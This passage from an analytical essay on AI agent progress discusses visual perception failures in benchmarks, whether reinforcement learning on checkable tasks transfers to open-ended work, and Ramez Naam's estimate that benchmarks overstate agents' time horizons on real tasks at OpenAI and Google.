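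The essay also mentions two other causes: good pretraining data that combines text with images is scarcer, and video fills a model's context quickly, at about a million tokens an hour. *TuringSpace* (2026) suggests that the models' main weakness is vision. It tested models on interactive visual puzzles that they had to solve by clicking and dragging. Misreading the screen caused 57% of the failures, while problems with interaction caused 7%, and every click landed on its intended target. The puzzles differ from tasks like filling in a form, since they often require judging depth in a 3D scene.

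Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar weakness with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The test exaggerates how common such mistakes are, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had failed. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) also attributes 53% of failures on its visual tasks to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in the models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

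These results are a problem for the simplest version of Patel's explanation. A count of mugs is as easy to check as a sum, and a model can practise on the same picture thousands of times. If practice that is easy to check and repeat were enough, RL could have fixed this weakness. Perhaps companies haven't trained much on such tasks. Or perhaps RL mainly improves how a model uses information, which helps little if the model has misread the picture. Easily checked, repeatable practice probably did help coding agents improve faster, but the slower progress on computer use doesn't prove it, because coding also depends much less on vision.

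### Does practice carry over to other work?

AI companies are betting that practice on enough checkable tasks will produce an agent that can handle almost anything. Some skills do carry over to other tasks. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work in which RL on mathematics improved performance in other subjects more than fine-tuning on the same problems did. Their own group trained a model on long office tasks with many tools and no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. This fits their view that RL teaches general habits, such as checking every requirement before finishing.

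SWE-Bench Pro is still a benchmark that a program can score. Patel doubts that skills will carry over so easily to building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Those tasks take months, the world doesn't reset between attempts, and it is hard to tell which decision made the difference. Patel cites Dario Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they work with longer contexts than they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks may not prepare models for long ones, but admits that this may be reading too much into it. The SWE-Marathon result is slight evidence against this, since Kimi solved four more projects lasting several hours after extra RL that included no comparable tasks, but four is too few to settle the question.

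The evidence on tasks without a clear answer is mixed. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on tasks that are easy to check. But Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a human expert's. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of these comparisons.

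That doesn't necessarily show skills carrying over from mathematics and code, because companies also train directly on professional tasks. Where no program can check an answer, experts write a list of criteria and a second model grades the work against it. OpenAI used this kind of grading, along with checkable tasks, for its deep research agent. So a model that gets better at writing reports may have had RL on that task. Kourabi and Patel credit extra RL training for better slides and spreadsheets in particular. This would still be progress from RL, but each kind of work would need new training, which is slower and more expensive than training a general skill once.

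### Do agents do worse in real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the two companies to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time at each company, then compared it with the time horizon predicted from the models' ECI scores. The prediction was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. RL on checkable tasks has the same bias, so it could improve benchmark scores more than usefulness.

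Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, but those compare the companies' figures with a prediction of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. These larger ratios imply that the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's figure with a prediction for its own model.

Naam lists three objections that critics have raised. One is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for predicting a time horizon. Measuring directly on METR's tasks would avoid the conversion, but the uncertainty in METR's own figures is too small to explain the gap. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, not 33. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which use each company's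 own model, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of a company's tasks as written. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, so a high success threshold can make the same agent look far worse at work than on a benchmark.

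The gap looks smaller at a 50% success threshold than at 80%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. That is about ten times the 80% horizon that Naam's figures imply. The best public models reach up to 27 hours at 50% on METR's checkable tasks. The models and tasks differ, but this suggests a gap of roughly ten times, which is still large.

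OpenAI's descriptions of its agents also depend on what counts as success. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The data Naam uses come from a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. An agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take two to four hours.

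Agents' uneven results at OpenAI don't fit the RL explanation neatly. By Udinmwen's account, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A program can usually test code, so on a simple version of the explanation, agents should do well at those coding tasks. But the tasks may have been much longer or harder than the checks, and testing changes to a large computing system can be slow and expensive. In that case, the results would fit Patel's argument that being able to check an answer isn't enough if each attempt costs too much.
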